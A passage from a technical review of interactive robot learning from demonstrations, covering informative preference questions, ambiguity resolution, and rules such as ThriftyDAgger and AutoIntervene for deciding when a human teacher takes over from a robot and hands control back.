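| Probability that the weight is 3, after the answer "near" | 9% | 47% |
| Probability that the weight is 3, after the answer "far" | 66% | 95% |
| Expected information gain | 0.21 bits | 0.05 bits |

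The question with two level mugs is, on average, more than four times as informative as the question with the tilted mug. A teacher who accepts a tilt to stay clear of the laptop almost certainly cares about the laptop, but there is only about a 6% chance of getting that answer, and the usual answer barely changes what the learner believes.

If the two carries are identical, the teacher can only choose at random, so the information gain is zero. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020) points out that an earlier criterion, volume removal, can select such pairs. In a user study for *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), participants answered 15 questions chosen by each criterion. Several of the volume-removal pairs looked the same to them, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from the information-gain questions.

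Even an error-free choice between two options provides at most one bit of information. A learner would therefore need at least ten such answers to identify one of 1,000 equally likely reward functions, and more if the answers are noisy.

### The informed prior

Expected information gain also depends on what the learner believes before it asks anything. A learner that takes the ten carries at face value starts out believing that the teacher hardly cares about the laptop, and it has to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

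*Asking Smarter Questions*, which Merker, Walker and Bobu published in October 2026, uses the diagnosis from ASQ to fix the starting point. The method summarises what the demonstrations suggest as a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, over the reward weights. It then edits this distribution to produce what the paper calls an informed prior:

- For features that the teacher taught well, it keeps the estimate.
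- For unclear features, it discards the estimate and starts with no preference for any weight.
- For features that a language model considers irrelevant, it keeps the weight close to zero. The model votes ten times, and the more votes agree, the tighter the hold.

Most of the remaining uncertainty concerns the unclear features, so the pairs with the highest information gain tend to differ in those features, and the method needs no separate rule to aim its questions. Before each set of questions, the robot can also tell the teacher which feature to focus on. It then treats the answers as evidence about that feature alone.

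The simulations covered 20 combinations of scene and neglected features. On average, the informed prior scored 13.0% higher than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% higher after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four questions, when the arm carried a pointed utensil and the demonstrations had neglected both its distance from a person and whether it pointed at that person. Editing only the irrelevant features helped less, which suggests that much of the benefit came from discarding the misleading estimates.

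The edit can also discard a good estimate if the diagnosis flags a feature that the teacher had taught well. The robot then performs worse until it has enough answers to replace that estimate.

Telling the teacher where to look helped early in the simulations, but when only one feature was unclear, the score later declined. The method limits the total size of the weights, so as answers about the laptop accumulate, its weight grows and the others shrink. The answers contain no information about how to balance those other weights. The paper proposes widening the teacher's attention as features become clear, but leaves the timing to future work.

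Twelve people then compared pairs of simulated carries on a screen, answering ten questions about each task. The informed prior and the explanation each improved the learned reward by similar amounts, and using both improved it by more than the two separate gains combined. Participants also found the questions easier with an explanation. However, the researchers gave the program the correct diagnosis of what was unclear, and a simulated teacher had supplied the demonstrations. The study therefore shows that the questions work when the diagnosis is correct, but it didn't test how much they help when the diagnosis is wrong. Some participants also felt constrained. One wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, the same problem that caused the decline in the simulations.

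The available movements limit what the robot can ask. In a test with a knife and a cat in a kitchen, the program chose its pairs of movements from a precomputed bank. Few of these movements stayed clear of both the cat and the stove, so the program had few chances to ask how to balance the two. Even so, after ten questions the informed prior produced paths that avoided both, while standard preference learning brought the knife closer to whichever one the demonstrations had neglected.

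### When a good question misleads the teacher

Teachers also draw conclusions about the robot from the questions it asks. *Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2022) describes a robot that knows where to stack the dishes but not how high to carry them. To get the most information about height, it may show one low path that ends at the stack and one high path that leaves the dishes somewhere else. The teacher then concludes that the robot still doesn't know where the dishes go.

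Their remedy is to choose the question that maximises

expected information gain + λ × b,

where b is the probability that a watcher would assign to what the robot has actually learned, and λ sets how much this counts. The model of the watcher is simple: people expect the robot to vary the features it is unsure about and to keep the others the same. Fifty people in an online study drew the right conclusions from questions chosen on this basis. As the robot learns, the information gain of any further question shrinks, so later questions increasingly just show what it has learned.

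In a simulation with 100 artificial users, the robot chose questions to help it learn quickly, to show the user what it knew, or both. Questions chosen for only one of these goals did no better than random questions on the other. The combined criterion did about as well on each goal as the better single-goal method.

In a study with ten people, participants could stop teaching whenever they thought the robot was ready. It was usually ready after two to four questions. With purely informative questions, participants never became confident and answered all 12. With the combined criterion, they stopped after about six. In another task, the robot could not learn which cup to pick up, and Habibian and colleagues report that people noticed this only with the combined criterion. That result is harder to trust because the appendix gives the cup an average rating of 6.75 on a 7-point scale where 7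 means fully learned. The appendix lists the same figures for a different survey item, so the rating may be a misprint.

The informed prior doesn't remove the problem. Once the robot has told the teacher to consider only the laptop, it assumes that the teacher ignores everything else, so it has no reason to avoid showing a level mug in one carry and a tilted one in the other. Naming the unclear feature may keep the teacher from drawing the wrong conclusion, and participants in *Asking Smarter Questions* did report a better understanding of what each question was for. But the teacher can't tell from the explanation what the robot already knows. The study also couldn't show whether participants would have known when to stop, because everyone answered a fixed number of questions. A designer who lets the teacher decide when to stop has good reason to add Habibian and colleagues' term.

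### Ambiguous goals and actions

The laptop example concerns how much a feature matters. A demonstration can also leave open which object the movement is relative to. Suppose a teacher guides the gripper to a cup on a coaster, and the next day the cup and the coaster are apart. The demonstration doesn't show which one the robot should go to.

Franzese, Celemin and Kober (2020), in *Learning Interactively to Resolve Ambiguity in Reference Frame Selection*, developed a method called LIRA for this case. A reference frame is a set of coordinates attached to an object, and LIRA records where each movement ended relative to every object's frame. In a new scene, it proceeds as follows:

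1. It calculates where the movement would end if it depended on each object in turn.
2. It rules out objects that don't fit the demonstrations or some common-sense rules. For example, if the gripper carried the cup in the next movement, the previous one was probably aimed at the cup.
3. It groups the objects whose end points coincide in the new scene.
4. If there is more than one group, the arm moves toward the end point of the largest group and waits for feedback. The teacher can say whether it is right, or simply push the arm toward the correct place.

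While the cup is still on the coaster, both objects give the same end point, so LIRA postpones its question until the answer would change the robot's movement. ASQ instead asks about an unclear feature as soon as it finds one, even if the laptop may never be in the way again.

In a study with 12 people who taught a robot arm to stack boxes, LIRA cut teaching time by at least half. Correcting the arm by pushing it took about one second, while a new demonstration took about two minutes. The baseline was weak, because it guessed among the objects and required a complete new demonstration after every wrong guess. LIRA treats the absence of a push as approval, so a teacher who looks away can approve a mistake by accident.

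*PARTNR* (Luijkx, Ajanović and colleagues, 2025) looks for ambiguity in the robot's choice of action. Its network receives a command and a camera image, and scores every point in the image as a place to pick something up or put it down. PARTNR then finds the separate peaks in these scores. In one example, the command is to pick up the red block, which scores 0.45, but an orange block scores 0.39. When the highest peak doesn't stand out enough, the robot requests a demonstration and adds it to the training data.

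The user chooses how cautious the robot should be by setting the share of would-be failures in which it should ask, and the program adjusts its threshold to match. The paper's formula moves the threshold the wrong way, probably because of a sign error. The command is clear, but red and orange nearly tie because the network distinguishes colours poorly. PARTNR treats this case like a truly ambiguous command and requests a demonstration.

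In simulation, with 1,500 demonstrations in total, PARTNR completed 80.3% of commands involving familiar colours, compared with 62.7% for the same kind of network trained only on demonstrations collected in advance. For new colours, the rates were 78.3% and 16.7%. Much of the second gap arose because PARTNR could request demonstrations with the new colours, while the other network never saw any. The gap for familiar colours is better evidence that PARTNR chose its requests well, though the requested demonstrations also covered situations the robot had reached through its own mistakes.

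### Looking again before asking

A robot can sometimes get the missing information without help by moving its camera, such as when a label faces away or the requested object is out of view. In *Active Perception for Embodied Disambiguation* (Liu and Yang, 2026), a vision-language model chooses between moving the camera, asking the user and selecting an object. Liu and Yang compared this with three methods that used only the first image, one of which guessed while the other two asked questions.

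Each method had one trial in each of nine real scenes. The robot that could move its camera found the right object in all nine, the two questioning methods in seven, and the guessing method in two. In five scenes, the requested object was visible but a detail such as its label was not. Both questioning methods solved these with one question per scene, while the robot with the movable camera asked no questions but needed up to 16 new views. Asking a question may be quicker for the robot, but it interrupts someone.

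The questioning methods failed in the two scenes where the requested medicine was outside the first image. In one of these scenes, they asked the user to confirm or choose among boxes the robot could see, then selected a wrong one. Moving the camera also made necessary questions clearer, because the robot could then offer medicines by name. A robot with only the first image asked about "the object on the right with a colorful pattern". With one trial per scene, the exact success rates mean little, but no question about the visible boxes could have located a medicine the robot had never seen.

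### Features that nobody listed

A similar limit applies to preferences. ASQ and the informed prior need a list of candidate features, and LIRA needs a list of candidate objects. Suppose the teacher has been steering the mug around a power strip, but the list doesn't include power strips. The learner may attribute the detours to the laptop or to the person beside the table. It can then ask several well-chosen questions about those, find that more questions would add little information, and stop with the wrong reward function. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) attributes this kind of error to methods that estimate which of their hypotheses is correct without checking whether any of them is.

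The language model's filter can create the same gap. Both of Merker and colleagues' methods prompt the model to judge what a typical person would consider necessary and to reject a feature if its effect is unclear. A teacher with an unusual wish, such as keeping coffee away from the fruit, may never get a question about it. The informed prior still allows some recovery because it holds the feature's weight near zero rather than fixing it at zero. But if the robot has told the teacher to focus on the laptop, the learner won't treat any answer as evidence about fruit.

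A longer list means more possibilities to compare. With four features, ASQ has 16 possible sets, and with eight it has 256. Franzese and colleagues added a candidate for every pair of objects to handle a cup that belonged midway between two of them. With six objects, that means 15 extra candidates and potentially more questions.

A robot can at least check how well its best hypothesis explains what the teacher did. In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), a robot learned less from physical corrections it couldn't explain, so it drew fewer wrong lessons from them. The later work on misspecification applies the same check to demonstrations. The check can reveal that the robot's hypotheses are missing something, but not what. LIRA gets a similar warning if the teacher rejects every candidate. But in the version where the teacher moves the gripper to the right place, LIRA accepts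 the nearest candidate even if the teacher meant something else.

In Cakmak and Thomaz's study, a human learning to sort blue objects into a bin asked whether colour was the only criterion or there were other requirements. A robot could ask the same thing about the mug, but it would then have to turn an answer such as "keep it away from the power strip" into a feature it can measure. None of these methods includes that step.

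## Deciding when the teacher takes over

If the arm lacks the skill to get the mug past the laptop, either the teacher or the learner has to decide when the teacher should take over. The teacher needs to take over before the coffee spills on the keyboard, but not so often that the arm saves them little work.

### Human-gated and robot-gated takeovers

In a human-gated system, the teacher decides when to take over. The teacher knows what the task is for and often sees more than the learner does. In the driving experiments by Kelly and colleagues, the learner received seven numbers, including its speed and its distances to the lane edges and the nearest obstacles, while the driver could see the road. A watching teacher can also catch mistakes that the learner makes with complete confidence.

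But the teacher has to react in time. Kelly and colleagues warn that HG-DAgger doesn't suit tasks in which a person can't quickly recognise and respond to danger. Suppose the arm moves at 30 centimetres per second and the teacher needs one second to notice a drift and grab the joystick. By then the mug has travelled 30 centimetres, which is more than the 20-centimetre gap it was supposed to keep.

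Robot gating lets the teacher do something else, but the learner then has to detect trouble from signals it can compute itself, preferably before anything has visibly gone wrong. It also has to be able to wait safely until the teacher arrives. A robot arm can do this by holding a mug still, but a car in fast traffic can't stop in its lane.

### Low confidence

A designer can also combine the two. Chernova (2009), in *Confidence-Based Robot Policy Learning from Demonstration*, introduced Confidence-Based Autonomy, in which the learner requests help and the teacher can also correct it unasked. The learner chooses from a short list of actions, and its classifier attaches a confidence to each choice. Before acting, it makes two checks:

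- **Distance.** The present situation must resemble a recorded one. The limit is three times the average distance between a recorded situation and its nearest neighbour.
- **Confidence.** The classifier's confidence must exceed a threshold based on its own mistakes. The program classifies demonstrations that it held back from training and averages the confidence of its wrong answers, separately for each decision boundary.

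If either check fails, the robot stops and requests a demonstration. It keeps sensing while it waits, and resumes on its own if the scene becomes one it can handle. The distance check is there because a classifier can be most confident where it has no data. For example, if the recorded situations form a ring, many classifiers assign their highest confidence to the empty middle.

*Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* (Chernova and Veloso, 2014) compared several ways of choosing demonstrations in a simulator where a fast car has to weave through slower traffic. When the learner received only the demonstrations it requested, it stopped asking after 504 but still spent 1.9% of the final test in contact with another car. It was confident when it made these mistakes, which were typically merges slightly too close to another car. When the teacher could also correct mistakes,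 the learner received 703 demonstrations and its final policy had no collisions.

Corrections without any requests also produced a collision-free policy, and took only 547 demonstrations. But the learner had 278 collisions during training, compared with 188 when it could also ask for help. In the combined method, the learner's requests supplied 83% of all demonstrations, but the teacher's corrections supplied 73% of the last hundred. As the learner's confidence rises, it stops asking, and the teacher has to find the errors that remain. One of the researchers was the only teacher, and the simulator paused for every request, so the experiment doesn't show how well an ordinary user would cope.

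A correction in this system records the right action for the situation where the mistake began, but the robot normally still finishes the wrong action, because Chernova feared that interrupting it could leave the robot unstable. Low confidence can also trigger pointless requests. If the teacher goes around an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, the classifier's confidence in either action stays low, and the robot keeps asking in the same place.

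### Disagreement with the teacher and within an ensemble

A system can try to catch confident mistakes by predicting whether the teacher would act differently. In *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Zhang and Cho (2016) trained a second network to do this and called the method SafeDAgger. In their racing simulator, a situation counted as unsafe if the learner's steering differed from the teacher's by more than 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1. The second network learned to recognise such situations from the learner's processed camera image, so the system could call the teacher without first finding out what the teacher would do.

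In the simulator, a learner trained only by behaviour cloning drove the test tracks without failure when the second network could hand control to the teacher. The network did so about 7% of the time on empty roads and 11% in traffic. After three more rounds of training, the learner drove perfectly without the teacher. The teacher, however, was a program that had the exact positions of the other cars. It responded immediately and consistently, and could be interrupted freely.

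A disagreement of the same size can be harmless in one place and disastrous in another. Moving the mug five centimetres doesn't matter in the middle of an empty table, but it might next to the laptop. Zhang and Cho's measure also ignored braking, so if the teacher would steer straight and brake for a stopped car, a learner that steered straight without braking counted as safe.

Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2018), in *EnsembleDAgger*, added that a learner can agree with the teacher by chance in an unfamiliar situation. They trained an ensemble, a group of networks that learn the same task separately. The networks propose similar actions in situations close to the demonstrations, but their proposals diverge farther away, so the researchers used the variance of the proposals to measure the learner's uncertainty. Under their rule, the learner may act only if its uncertainty is low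 and its action is close to the teacher's.

Menda and colleagues tested the disagreement rule and the doubt rule separately on a simulated pendulum that a motor has to balance upright, with each rule set to approve the same number of situations. The disagreement rule approved scattered situations, some of them dangerous, where the learner's action happened to match the teacher's. The doubt rule approved situations close to the demonstrations. On a simulated running robot, the doubt rule again gave the better trade-off between how fast the learner improved and how well learner and teacher performed together.

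Doubt is a good warning only if unfamiliar situations are the dangerous ones. That holds when teachers keep well away from danger, but some tasks take them close to it every time. If the only route for the mug runs between the laptop and a wall, every demonstration goes through the gap, so the networks all agree on what to do there, yet a small wobble still spills the coffee. Menda and colleagues call these places bottlenecks and left them for future work. Their full rule also needs the teacher's action whenever doubt is low, so the teacher can't leave during training.

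### The takeover rule in ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al., 2021) became a standard point of comparison for robot-gated methods, in which the robot decides when to request a takeover. It asks the teacher to take over when the situation is unfamiliar or when the robot will probably fail if it continues. The second condition catches bottlenecks that a test for unfamiliarity alone would miss.

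The first signal, novelty, is the variance among the actions proposed by the ensemble's five networks, averaged over the actions' components, such as sideways movement and rotation. Each network learns from a different random resample of the teacher's data.

The second signal is

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) estimates the probability that the robot will complete the task if it takes action a in situation s and then follows its own policy. Another network learns Q from recorded steps by the teacher and the robot. If a step's situation already meets the goal, the target for Q is 1. Otherwise the target is 0.9999 times the network's own estimate for the next step. Success therefore spreads backwards through the recordings, step by step, while an attempt that gets stuck has no success to pass back. If seven in ten attempts from some point succeed, Q there should settle near 0.7 and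 risk near 0.3. (The factor 0.9999 hardly matters, because even over 175 steps it lowers the estimate by less than 2%.)

The robot requests a takeover if

novelty > δ or risk > β.

The teacher can set δ and β indirectly by stating a budget α, the share of time steps at which a request is acceptable. The program then sets each threshold so that a fraction α of the robot's past situations exceed it. With α = 0.01 and 5,000 past situations, the 50 most novel ones are above δ and the 50 riskiest are above β. The program recalculates both thresholds after every episode. The robot gets control back under a stricter rule.

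Since either signal can trigger a request, the total can reach about twice the budget. In the peg experiment described below, α was 1%, and the robot requested takeovers for novelty at 1.15% of steps and for risk at 0.79%. The budget also doesn't limit how long a takeover lasts. In that experiment, the teacher performed 4,153 of the 10,000 training steps, or 42%.

If the robot asks for help in the riskiest 1% of situations, the threshold fixes roughly how often it asks, however dangerous those situations are. A robot arm carrying mugs would still ask for help if it never spilled, and may need help far more often if it spilled every second mug. The designer therefore has to check the failure rate separately.

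Risk also depends on what counts as success. If the goal is a mug standing upright at the far end of the table, the agent succeeds even if the mug skims the keyboard on the way, and nothing would lead the risk network to flag the motion. The designer would have to include clearance from the keyboard in the definition of success, and can do that only once the teacher has made that requirement known.

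### The peg and cable experiments

Hoque and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated arm that picks up a ring and threads it over a fixed peg. The task has two bottlenecks, the grasp and the placement. Every interactive method started from the same 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. During takeovers, a person steered the arm with a keyboard. LazyDAgger, one of the comparison methods, is a version of SafeDAgger that keeps the teacher in control for longer after a takeover begins. The last column counts the actions the teacher supplied beyond the first 30 demonstrations.

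| Method | Successes alone, out of 100 | Successes with takeovers allowed, out of 20 | Extra human actions in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 24 | – | 1,317 |
| SafeDAgger | 24 | 17 | 1,540 |
| LazyDAgger | 48 | 11 | 996 |
| HG-DAgger | 57 | 20 | 1,705 |
| ThriftyDAgger without novelty | 49 | 12 | 2,555 |
| ThriftyDAgger without risk | 49 | 18 | 936 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 73 | 20 | 4,153 |

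Hoque and colleagues conclude that the robot's requests were as informative as takeovers chosen by an expert. The table doesn't quite establish this, because ThriftyDAgger collected more than twice as many human actions as HG-DAgger, which may explain part of its lead. The amount of data can't be the only factor, since the version without novelty also collected more than HG-DAgger and did worse. But the two methods were never compared on equal amounts of data, and each had only one training run. On a second simulated task, stacking one block on another, ThriftyDAgger did only about as well as HG-DAgger.

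The assisted trials test the takeover rule more directly. The robot asked for help in time to complete all 20. Without the novelty signal it completed only 12, which suggests that the risk estimate often fails to detect trouble in unfamiliar situations. This is to be expected, since the network was not trained on outcomes from such situations.

In a physical experiment, a surgical robot had to lay a cable in a figure of eight around four pegs, using only camera images. Without human help, it succeeded in 12 of 15 trials after training with ThriftyDAgger, 10 after HG-DAgger and none after behaviour cloning. The two interactive methods used similar numbers of human actions, and the two-trial difference between them could easily be due to chance.

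The peg learner consisted of small networks that received the joint angles and the ring's position directly, and each was trained from scratch on the teacher's data alone. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of what a current robot policy would achieve, but the problem of combining novelty with risk remains.

### What a takeover costs the teacher

Hoque and colleagues measure the burden on the teacher as

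burden = switches × (delay + actions per intervention).

A switch is a transfer of control to the teacher. The delay is the total time the teacher loses in dropping other work to help and later returning to it. All times are in steps, with one human action per step. The peg results list total human actions per episode (switches × actions per intervention), so the burden per episode is switches × delay + human actions.

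SafeDAgger needed 3.89 switches and 19.8 human actions per episode, and ThriftyDAgger needed 0.88 and 43.6. Their burdens are equal when

3.89 × delay + 19.8 = 0.88 × delay + 43.6,

which gives a delay of 7.9 steps. ThriftyDAgger is therefore cheaper once a switch costs more than about 8 steps. If the teacher makes one keystroke per second, that is 8 seconds, which is not long for someone who has to stop writing an email, look at the scene and work out what went wrong.

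These averages cover only successful episodes. Over the whole training run, SafeDAgger required 334 switches and 1,540 human actions, while ThriftyDAgger required 84 switches and 4,153 human actions. These totals move the break-even point to a little over 10 human actions per switch.

The next table applies the formula to all four methods, again for successful episodes.

| Method | Switches | Human actions | Burden with a 10-step delay | Burden with a 60-step delay |
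|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 58.7 | 253.2 |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 27.8 | 100.8 |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 35.2 | 109.7 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 52.4 | 96.4 |

ThriftyDAgger burdens the teacher less than LazyDAgger only if a switch is as much of a burden as more than about 52 steps, and less than HG-DAgger only if the figure is above 38. The reasons to use it are therefore the better policy it produced, or a teacher who finds interruptions very disruptive.

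The formula used for the comparison with HG-DAgger counts watching as no effort, but HG-DAgger's teacher also watched the robot perform about 97 actions per episode. With a 10-step delay, ThriftyDAgger takes less effort from the teacher if watching one step is more than about 18% as tiring as steering one. How tiring watching is depends on the teacher and on how many robots they have to watch.

### Learning when the teacher would step in

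All the robot-gated rules so far rely on a signal that someone expects to accompany trouble. A designer can also learn from the teacher's own takeovers. As a first step, Kelly and colleagues recorded the ensemble's doubt each time the driver took the wheel in their HG-DAgger experiments, and used the average over the last quarter of the takeovers as a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations above the threshold collided 12 times as often per metre as those that started below it, and left the road 20 times as often. Takeovers can therefore help set a useful threshold on doubt, but such a threshold still misses bottlenecks that are familiar to the agent, where doubt is low.

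Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, replaced doubt with a network that imitates the decision to intervene. Their method, AIM, works as follows:

1. For the first two episodes, the teacher watches and takes over whenever they see fit.
2. For each situation in which the teacher acted, the network learns a score of −1 for the teacher's action. It learns +1 for the learner's current action if this differs from the teacher's by more than a set tolerance.
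3. A second training term passes scores backwards in time, so that a situation gets a higher score if it tends to lead to a disagreement later.
4. From then on, the learner requests a takeover when the score of its intended action is above the 95th percentile of the scores for its past situations.

When all the networks in an ensemble choose the same wrong action, their variance is low, so a method that relies on variance does not request help. AIM still learns a score of +1 there if the teacher's recorded action is different. Once the learner's actions match the teacher's, the +1 labels disappear and the scores fall. On a simple test road with traffic cones and a roadblock, AIM had stopped requesting help after 4,000 training steps, while ThriftyDAgger still requested it near the obstacles.

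Cai and colleagues also ran a harder driving test, with heavy traffic and new roads, and allowed each method 2,000 steps of the expert's time. AIM's learner reached its destination in 82% of trials, close to the expert's 84%. The success rates for the other methods were 60% for EnsembleDAgger, 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 61% for HG-DAgger. The expert controlled a similar share of the training steps under AIM (24%) and ThriftyDAgger (21%), so AIM's advantage seems to come from asking at better moments. Without passing scores backwards, AIM's success rate fell to 57%.

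The comparison with HG-DAgger depends on how much the expert's watching counts as effort. Cai and colleagues counted a step of watching the same as a step of steering, the opposite extreme from the burden formula. HG-DAgger therefore reached the limit on expert effort after 2,000 steps of driving, with about 900 expert actions to learn from. Under the same limit, AIM got about 1,900 expert actions and 7,700 steps of driving.

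A larger doubt is whether AIM imitates human decisions, because no humans took part in the experiment. The expert was a trained driving program, and in the first two episodes it intervened whenever its action differed from the learner's by more than a set tolerance. AIM uses the same kind of test to label its training data, so the expert's decisions matched the labels by design. A person may let a large deviation pass because the road is empty, or take over early because they are nervous. AIM also closely resembles SafeDAgger, since both predict disagreement with the teacher. Zhang and Cho had even suggested scoring situations and actions together. Cai and colleagues didn't include SafeDAgger in their comparison, so it is unknown how much AIM improves on it.

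### Policies that plan several actions at once

These rules all evaluate one action at a time, while most large robot policies now issue actions in chunks. If a chunk lasts one second and the monitor runs only when the policy produces a new one, a mug that starts to tip just after the chunk begins will go undetected for most of that second. A monitor can run more often than the policy, but then the designer has to decide which warnings are serious enough to abandon a chunk halfway. Gao and colleagues describe the same difficulty for robots that compute their next move while still carrying out the last, where something has to determine when new observations should replace the earlier plan.

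Variance also becomes harder to interpret. Menda and colleagues assumed that the teacher mostly has one preferred action in each situation. That assumption fails if the mug can pass the laptop on either side, and the two harmless paths can end up far apart over a whole chunk of actions.

Yuan and colleagues' policy steering avoids this because it compares the predicted outcomes of the proposals, not the movements themselves. In effect, this estimates the risk of a whole phase of the task, and unlike ThriftyDAgger's risk network, it can take the instruction into account. However, the system chooses only at decision points, such as before a grasp or a placement. If the arm begins to wobble between two of these points, the method has no rule for calling the teacher until the next one.

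## Handing control back to the learner

Once the teacher has steered the mug past the laptop, the reason for the takeover is gone, but the arm may still be unable to finish the task. A takeover rule evaluates an action the learner is about to take. During a takeover the learner isn't acting, so a handback rule has to evaluate what it would do next if it had control. The correct next action may also have changed during the takeover. If the teacher has already put the mug down, the arm should release the handle, not resume the carry.

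In a human-gated system, the teacher also decides when to hand control back. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger* that the teacher has to guess how the robot will behave afterwards. A teacher who lets go too early has to take over again, while waiting too long means doing work the robot could have done.

### Hysteresis

A robot-gated system can use hysteresis, which means setting a stricter risk threshold for returning control to the learner than for handing it to the human. If both used the same threshold, control would switch back and forth whenever the risk hovered around that value.

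The table shows who has control under each rule for a sequence of ten invented risk scores. With one threshold, the teacher (T) has control whenever the risk is above 0.50, and the learner (L) has control otherwise. With two thresholds, the teacher takes over when the risk rises above 0.50 and keeps control until it falls below 0.30.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
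| Risk | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| One threshold | L | L | T | L | T | L | T | L | L | L |
| Two thresholds | L | L | T | T | T | T | T | T | L | L |

One threshold produces six switches, counting both directions, and two thresholds produce two. In exchange, the teacher steers for six steps instead of three. If a switch costs the teacher as much time as c steps of steering, the totals are 6c + 3 and 2c + 6, so hysteresis saves effort whenever c is above 0.75. (The example keeps the scores the same under both rules. In practice they would depend on who was steering.)

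LazyDAgger applies this idea to SafeDAgger, which uses predicted disagreement both to start and to end a takeover, so a wrong prediction of agreement can end one almost at once. LazyDAgger uses the prediction only to start a takeover. While the teacher steers, it measures the actual distance between the teacher's command and the one the learner would have given, and returns control when that distance falls below a second, lower threshold. During training it also adds random noise to the teacher's commands so that the recordings cover more situations.

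On three simulated walking and running robots, with a program as the teacher, LazyDAgger made 79%, 56% and 46% fewer switches than SafeDAgger. Hoque and colleagues then had a person help a real robot to smooth, align and fold a cloth. With LazyDAgger's rule the robot succeeded in 8 of 10 trials and switched 21 times, compared with 2 successes and 53 switches with SafeDAgger's. But the appendix lists the same value for both of LazyDAgger's thresholds in the cloth test, so hysteresis can't explain that gain. The more likely cause is that LazyDAgger measured the disagreement instead of predicting it. In the simulations, changing the second threshold only modestly affected performance and the teacher's workload.

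### The return rule in ThriftyDAgger

ThriftyDAgger requests a takeover when either novelty or risk is high. It returns control only when two conditions hold together:

‖learner's action − teacher's action‖² < δᵣ and risk < βᵣ.

The first condition replaces the novelty test, because the teacher's own action indicates more directly whether the situation is familiar to the learner. The second condition depends on this, since the risk estimate is reliable only in familiar situations. Hoque and colleagues set δᵣ to the average disagreement in situations the teacher has visited, and βᵣ to the median risk of the learner's past situations. With a budget of 1%, a risk in the top 1% triggers a takeover, and the learner resumes only after the risk falls below the median. This strictness is the main reason that ThriftyDAgger's teacher supplied so many actions in the peg experiment.

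A median also doesn't adapt to a learner that has become good at the task. Even if the arm almost never spills, half of its past situations lie above the median, and the rule prevents a handback in all of them. The designer can choose a higher percentile to shorten takeovers.

Measured disagreement can also block a handback when the teacher and the learner would pass a laptop on different sides, even though either route would work.

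### Waiting for a familiar stretch

*Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation* (Biré, Kobanda and colleagues, 2024) presents RND-DAgger, a method that measures how novel a situation is instead of comparing actions. It uses two networks. The first has random, fixed weights, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output in situations from the training data. Its predictions are accurate in familiar situations and poor in new ones, so its error serves as the novelty score.

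RND-DAgger uses the same threshold to give the expert control and to return it to the learner, but returns it only after the score has stayed below the threshold for a minimum number of consecutive frames. On a simulated running robot, this waiting period cut the number of takeovers during training from 1,985 to 708, with little change in final performance. When Biré and colleagues added a waiting period to LazyDAgger on the same task, the expert never gave control back within an episode. The waiting period and LazyDAgger's own safeguard each work alone, but a designer who combines them has to check that the learner can still regain control.

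These experiments used programs as experts. In a racing game with a human expert, RND-DAgger's learner did about as well as HG-DAgger's and took less of the expert's time, because the expert didn't have to watch it drive.

However, RND-DAgger's score misses familiar bottlenecks, as other novelty tests do. The method would therefore return control to the learner in the gap between the laptop and the wall, even if the arm was about to wobble.

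### AutoIntervene

Tang and Zhi (2026), in *AutoIntervene*, check both the situation and the action that the learner proposes for it. Their robot has two arms and three cameras, and its policy predicts 100 actions at a time. The monitor works as follows:

1. It builds a memory from the recordings used to train the policy. Each entry holds the camera images from one moment, in compressed form, and the 40 actions that followed, which cover about 1.3 seconds.
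2. At each check, the policy proposes actions for the current images. It keeps doing this while the teacher steers, but the robot doesn't carry out the proposals.
3. The monitor finds the 16 entries whose images best match the current ones. It rates each entry by its worst-matching camera, so that a good view from one camera can't hide a mismatch in another.
4. For each arm, it picks the three of these entries whose actions are closest to the proposal. It then continues with the arm that has the poorer match.
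5. Those three entries supply two scores. Visual support is the average similarity of their images to the current ones. Action risk is the average distance between their actions and the proposed ones, smoothed over the last five checks.

Despite its name, action risk isn't a probability of failure. It measures how far the proposal departs from what worked in similar-looking moments.

The monitor searches different parts of the memory depending on who has control. While the learner has control, it searches only short windows of the best-matching recordings, and these windows can only move forward. This is because camera images from the start and end of a carry look much the same, with a gripper holding a mug just above the table, but the arm should lift at the start and lower at the end. If the monitor searched the whole memory, recordings from the end could support a proposal to lower the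 mug too early. While the teacher has control, the monitor does search the whole memory, because the teacher may have taken the task to any stage.

The forward-moving windows also help detect an arm that keeps repeating a failed grasp. As the arm repeats the motion, the windows reach the end of their recordings, which triggers a call for the teacher to take over. In trials with a lowered object, the monitor called the teacher 10 times out of 10, compared with 3 out of 10 with fixed windows.

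A search of the whole memory tends to find closer matches than a search of a few windows, so takeover and handback need separate thresholds. Tang and Zhi compute these from six successful demonstrations that they keep out of the training data and the memory. They reject the worst 5% of values on each score for takeover and the worst 30% for handback. Even on these successful demonstrations, 5% to 10% of takeover checks and 30% to 60% of handback checks would fail, depending on how often both scores are bad at once.

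Transferring control in either direction requires two consecutive checks that agree. The monitor runs 5 times a second while the learner acts and 30 times a second while the teacher acts, so the checks are 0.2 and 0.03 seconds apart, respectively. An interval of 0.03 seconds is too short to filter out many brief fluctuations, so preventing a premature handback depends mainly on the stricter thresholds.

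### Automatic and manual switching

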